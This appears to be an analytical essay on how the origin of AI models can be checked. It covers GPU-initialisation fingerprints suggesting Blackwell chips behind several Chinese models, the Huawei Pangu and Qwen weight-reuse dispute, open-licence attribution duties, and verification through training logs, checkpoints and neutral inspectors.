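A model's hardware used to be nearly as hard to check as distillation. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026, shows that released weights can sometimes reveal which chip a model was started on. It finds traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

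The method relies on how GPUs generate random numbers. A training run from scratch begins by filling the weights with random numbers computed from a seed. The GPU computes many of them in parallel, and where each number goes in the weights can depend on how many processor cores the chip has. The same seed can therefore produce one arrangement on a B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and another on a GB200 or GB300, which have 152. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their initial values. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the seed and arrangement that reproduced them.

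| Company | Last model with older Hopper traces | First with Blackwell traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The sixth Blackwell model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more fine-tuning, so there may be only five separate training runs.

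Coincidence can't explain the matches. The search covered about six trillion combinations, and the highest of that many random scores is typically around 7.7 standard deviations (√(2 ln *N*) for *N* scores). Unemployment Labs allows for 8, but the strongest results for the six models range from 49 to 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, though with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. DePue reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

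The only alternative he identified is specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. He ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others.

The main limitation is that the traces identify the chip that created a model's starting weights, which may not be the chip that trained it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, from shortly before K3, is built on weights with Hopper traces but has a small part that matches Blackwell. It would be odd to start a large model on Blackwell and then train it on something else, so it is reasonable to infer that Blackwell was also used for training, but DePue doesn't present this as proven. The analysis also doesn't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules.

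If Blackwell chips did do the training, they did a lot of it. DePue estimates the number of chips from the standard approximation for training compute:

$$\text{chips} \approx \frac{6ND}{0.35\,F\,t}$$

*N* is the number of active parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *F* the chip's maximum speed, *t* the length of the run, and 0.35 the assumed fraction of maximum speed that the chips reach. This gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 over two to three months, with a plausible range of 1,000 to 8,000. As a check, the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed.

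These results are evidence against any claim that the six models were developed without recent US hardware. They don't cast doubt on the originality of the weights, since a company can train from scratch on foreign chips. Alibaba's newest readable models have Hopper traces, so Alibaba also appears to have depended on Nvidia. By contrast, DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained entirely on other AI chips.

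The same technique might help with Huawei's case. If Huawei started Pangu Pro MoE from random weights on Ascend, the model should have no Nvidia fingerprint. If Huawei started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, Pangu may have inherited one, even if Huawei did all its own training on Ascend. The test would work only if Qwen2.5-14B still has a readable fingerprint and someone can first undo the apparent reordering of Pangu's channels.

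### Use of Chinese models since the affair

Developers were using Chinese models heavily in 2026. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In the week to 6 September, Chinese models handled more tokens than US ones for the nineteenth week in a row, and four of the five most-used models were Chinese. The streak began in late April 2026, about ten months after HonestAGI's paper.

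Neither the Pangu affair nor the early distillation accusations stopped developers from adopting Chinese models, though the figures cannot show whether adoption would have been higher without these accusations. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, and developers can use a model heavily without trusting its origins. Johnson notes that many choose these models because they are cheap and good enough. These developers may not care whose weights the models came from.

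The closest evidence on stated trust is a June 2026 DIGITIMES headline that referred to Pangu's "credibility hit". It concerns only Huawei and is a journalist's judgement, not a survey of users.

US political pressure on Chinese models has stated grounds other than the Pangu affair. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), citing Axios, says that the US Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, and that other officials blocked them for fear of stifling innovation. This coincided with the Pangu affair, but the department reportedly based the rules on its power to secure domestic supply chains. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July 2026 over alleged theft from US companies through distillation. Huawei's alleged use of a Chinese competitor's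 weights is a separate matter, so it would be a mistake to count the sanctions threat among the affair's effects.

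## What do open licences require, and how could a model's origin be checked?

Alibaba's licence would have let Huawei build Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B without asking, as long as Huawei passed on the licence and kept Alibaba's notices. So if Huawei did use Qwen, the possible wrongs are leaving out those notices and giving a false account of the training. Neutral experts could best settle the question by examining Huawei's training logs and early versions of the weights. South Korea's government did something similar with five teams' models in January 2026.

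### What Alibaba's licence requires

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work, even commercially. The Korean company Upstage reuses its conditions for derivative works in a licence of its own, which ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, reproduces. Anyone who distributes a derivative work must:

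1. give recipients a copy of the licence;
2. put prominent notices on modified files stating that they changed them;
3. keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices from the original's source form, except any that don't apply to the new work;
4. pass on the attribution notices in the original's NOTICE file, if it has one.

Qwen2.5-14B's repository has a LICENSE file but no NOTICE file, so Huawei could have complied by including a copy of the licence and a few lines of attribution. Apache 2.0 doesn't require developers to describe how they trained a model, so Huawei could have met every condition and still published a technical report that never mentioned Qwen.

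HonestAGI's word "unauthorized" is therefore accurate only if Huawei used Qwen's weights and broke one of these conditions. Even then, a copyright claim might fail. Weights come from a training process rather than a human author, so it is unclear whether copyright protects them.

Huawei distributes Pangu Pro MoE under its own Pangu Model License Agreement. The model card, which a user copied to the *盘古 Pro MoE* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the agreement as permissive. A separate licence doesn't by itself conflict with Apache 2.0, which lets developers set their own terms for a derivative work if they otherwise meet its conditions. Tencent, for example, reproduces the Apache licence for a component called InstantMesh in one of its own licence files and notes that it modified the component. If Pangu contains Qwen's weights, Huawei needed to do the same for Qwen, but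 the licence section of its model card mentions only the Pangu agreement.

The answer could differ for other models. Interconnects (2026), a newsletter about open models, notes that Alibaba used a custom licence for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. DeepSeek also used a custom licence for V3, before moving to the permissive MIT licence with R1. The anonymous insider accuses Huawei of reusing V3 in a larger model.

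Hidden reuse may also become more expensive. In 2026 Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, while leading Chinese developers adopted more restrictive licences. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs an inference or fine-tuning service with Kimi K3, and MiniMax requires one for M3 above a revenue threshold. A company that secretly built a product on either model might owe the developer money as well as attribution.

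### The Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code

HonestAGI's evidence included the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code. Similar lines appear in Hugging Face's transformers library, the public code that many developers use to run open-weight models. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, credits Alibaba's Qwen team for several of the library's files in its copyright list, all under Apache 2.0. That licence requires developers who distribute copies of these files to keep the notice.

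The notice is therefore evidence of reused code, which Huawei called "common practice" according to Bloomberg Law, but not of reused weights. If anything, keeping the notice counts slightly in Huawei's favour on the licence question, because deleting it would have been a violation.

A missing notice can be a bigger problem. In Hugging Face's *Restore upstream attribution in NOTICE (Qwen3-8B)*, a contributor pointed out that the NOTICE file for a model called zen-multilingual credited only "Zen Authors", although the model's weights derived from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The contributor proposed a correction that named Qwen and its licence.

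One case can't show how common missing credit is, but credit can be left out by accident. Companies that download open models rarely keep records of how they alter them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A company without such records may not know whose notices it has to pass on.

### American models built on Chinese weights

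Nvidia, whose chips Huawei hopes to replace, also builds models on Qwen. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco and the AI company VAIL, examined Nvidia's Nemotron family. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 started from Qwen weights, ten from Nvidia's own and nine from Meta's Llama. One further model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so its weights passed from Alibaba to DeepSeek to Nvidia.

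Nvidia documents all of this, but its model names often don't reveal it. Only one of the 27 Qwen-based models has "Qwen" in its name, while the names of all nine Llama-based models begin with "Llama". This is probably because Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires derived models to carry the Llama name, and Apache 2.0 has no such rule. A licence can evidently make developers disclose a model's lineage, but Alibaba's requires little disclosure.

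Chang and colleagues also tested whether fingerprints agree with Nvidia's documentation. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit ranked 184 models by how similar their weights were, and the researchers counted the Qwen models among each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours. VAIL did the same with the 100 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159 models, using a fingerprint of how models behave when they run.

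| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, Cisco (weights) | Average Qwen share, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

The averages are in the expected order, but they don't identify an individual model's origin. In Cisco's data, Qwen models made up between one and five of the 15 neighbours (7% to 33%), both for models built on Qwen and for models built on Nvidia's own weights. A customer who found three Qwen models near an undocumented model would therefore have learned very little about its origin.

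The models built on Nvidia's own weights resemble Qwen more in behaviour than in weights. This could be because Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, but Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out that it came from differences between the two catalogues and methods.

### How two similar disputes ended

In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to Yicai Global, the two models had the same structure and configuration file. Neither similarity proves that the team copied weights.

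The most damaging evidence came from ancient Chinese texts known as the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist, said that his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reported that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same mistakes as his team's model. A team training independently would have been unlikely to produce a model with that ability, and even less likely to produce one with the same errors.

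Garg and Sharma apologised less than a week after the launch and said they had taken the model down, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that they admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers.

Alibaba could try a similar test on Pangu Pro MoE if it trained Qwen2.5-14B on distinctive private data. A positive result would be strong evidence, but a negative one would be weaker because trillions of tokens of further training might have erased what the model learned from that data.

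The dispute over Solar Open 100B had the opposite outcome. Upstage had built the model for a South Korean government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. He cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signal inside each layer.

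Cosine similarity is a poor test here. It measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and LayerNorm weights usually start at one and stay positive. If two unrelated lists have the same average *μ* and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}$$

This reaches 0.968 when *s* is 18% of *μ*. Two models with no shared history could therefore easily match Ko's figure. Pearson correlation doesn't have this problem, and KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage found no overlapping patterns when it used that measure instead.

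Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, also made a bad argument when he said, according to Digital Today, that the disputed weights were about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The first figure shows how little of the model Ko had examined, but it is not evidence about the rest.

Kim had better evidence in the company's records. On 2 January he presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. The records showed that the model's error started high and fell gradually, as expected when training begins from random weights. Ko apologised the next day for going public before cross-checking his analysis, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

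Upstage had also reused open-source code, and it corrected the wording of its licence credits during the dispute. As with Pangu, the critics had confused the origin of the code with the origin of the weights. Upstage answered the question about the weights within two days by opening its records, which Huawei is not known to have done.

### Four ways to check a model's origin

The easiest check is to ask developers to name the model they started from. Cisco wants the industry to make this routine, with a "model bill of materials" that lists a model's starting weights, main datasets, teacher models and licences. This would take developers little effort, and the main drawback for them would be losing the prestige of seeming to have done everything themselves.

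The law does little to enforce such disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on those models, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST treats models and datasets as parts of a supply chain. Cisco considers it an open question how lineage records in particular would fit into either.

Declarations also depend on the developer's honesty and care. Cisco warns that people can fake the documentation on model repositories. Huawei's own documents disagree on a basic fact, since its model card gives Pangu's pre-training data as 15T and its technical report as 13 trillion tokens. (HonestAGI's paper contains both figures, so that inconsistency may have come from Huawei.)

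Fingerprints don't depend on the developer's honesty and require no further work from the developer once it has published the weights, but their usefulness depends on their error rates. Particle News reports that Cisco's kit classified 96.4% of 111 test pairs correctly and missed four relationships where the architecture had changed drastically. Those four misses were its only errors, so it produced no false positives in this test. But turning a dense model into a mixture of experts is also a drastic change, so the kit might miss a case like Pangu.

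Cisco requires official documentation, verified checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis as proof that one model descends from another, and doesn't accept statistical similarity alone. That standard makes sense for a score that blends several signals, but it is too strict for a match like MDIR's, in which thousands of individual channels in one model are paired with channels in the other.

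Logs and checkpoints can help even where the suspected parent model is unpublished and fingerprints fail. A language model with random weights does little better than guess evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so its initial error, or loss, should be about the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Pangu Pro MoE this is

$$\ln(153{,}376) \approx 11.9$$

In a training log, a model that starts with trained weights normally has a far lower initial loss than one trained from scratch. A developer could forge a log or borrow one from another run, but forging a whole series of checkpoints would be much harder. An inspector could compare the earliest checkpoint with Qwen, then resume training from a later checkpoint and see whether the result came close to the next one.

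Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Pangu's 72 billion weights take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving them every 100 billion tokens over a run of 13 trillion would produce 130 checkpoints and fill about 19 terabytes, which is very little for a company running 4,000 chips. Repeating the training between two consecutive checkpoints would take less than 1% of the original computing. The bigger problem is that the records would reveal to rivals how Huawei trains its models.

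A developer would reveal less if it showed its records to a few experts from a neutral body instead of publishing them. South Korea's science ministry took this approach in the programme that Upstage had entered. Its criteria included random starting weights and a fully traceable training process. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), ten outside specialists reviewed the five teams' technical reports and training logs. Upstage passed, which is better evidence for its account than its own presentation or Ko's apology.

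The ministry disqualified another participant, Naver Cloud, for using weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process. The Asia Business Daily reports that officials saw no licensing problem with this, but the programme required Naver to reset the weights and train them again on its own data. Similarly, if Huawei used Qwen, its claim of independent development could be false even if the licence allowed the reuse.

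The Korean process had its own problems. Naver said it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's, but the ministry disregarded this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI, and that the ministry planned to clarify its "from scratch" rule for the next round. Inspectors need to decide in advance how much reuse to allow, particularly for models with several components.

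An inspector also needs a way to make companies cooperate. The Korean ministry had leverage because it controlled places in a national programme that supplied GPUs. HonestAGI had no such power over Huawei and could examine only what the company chose to publish.
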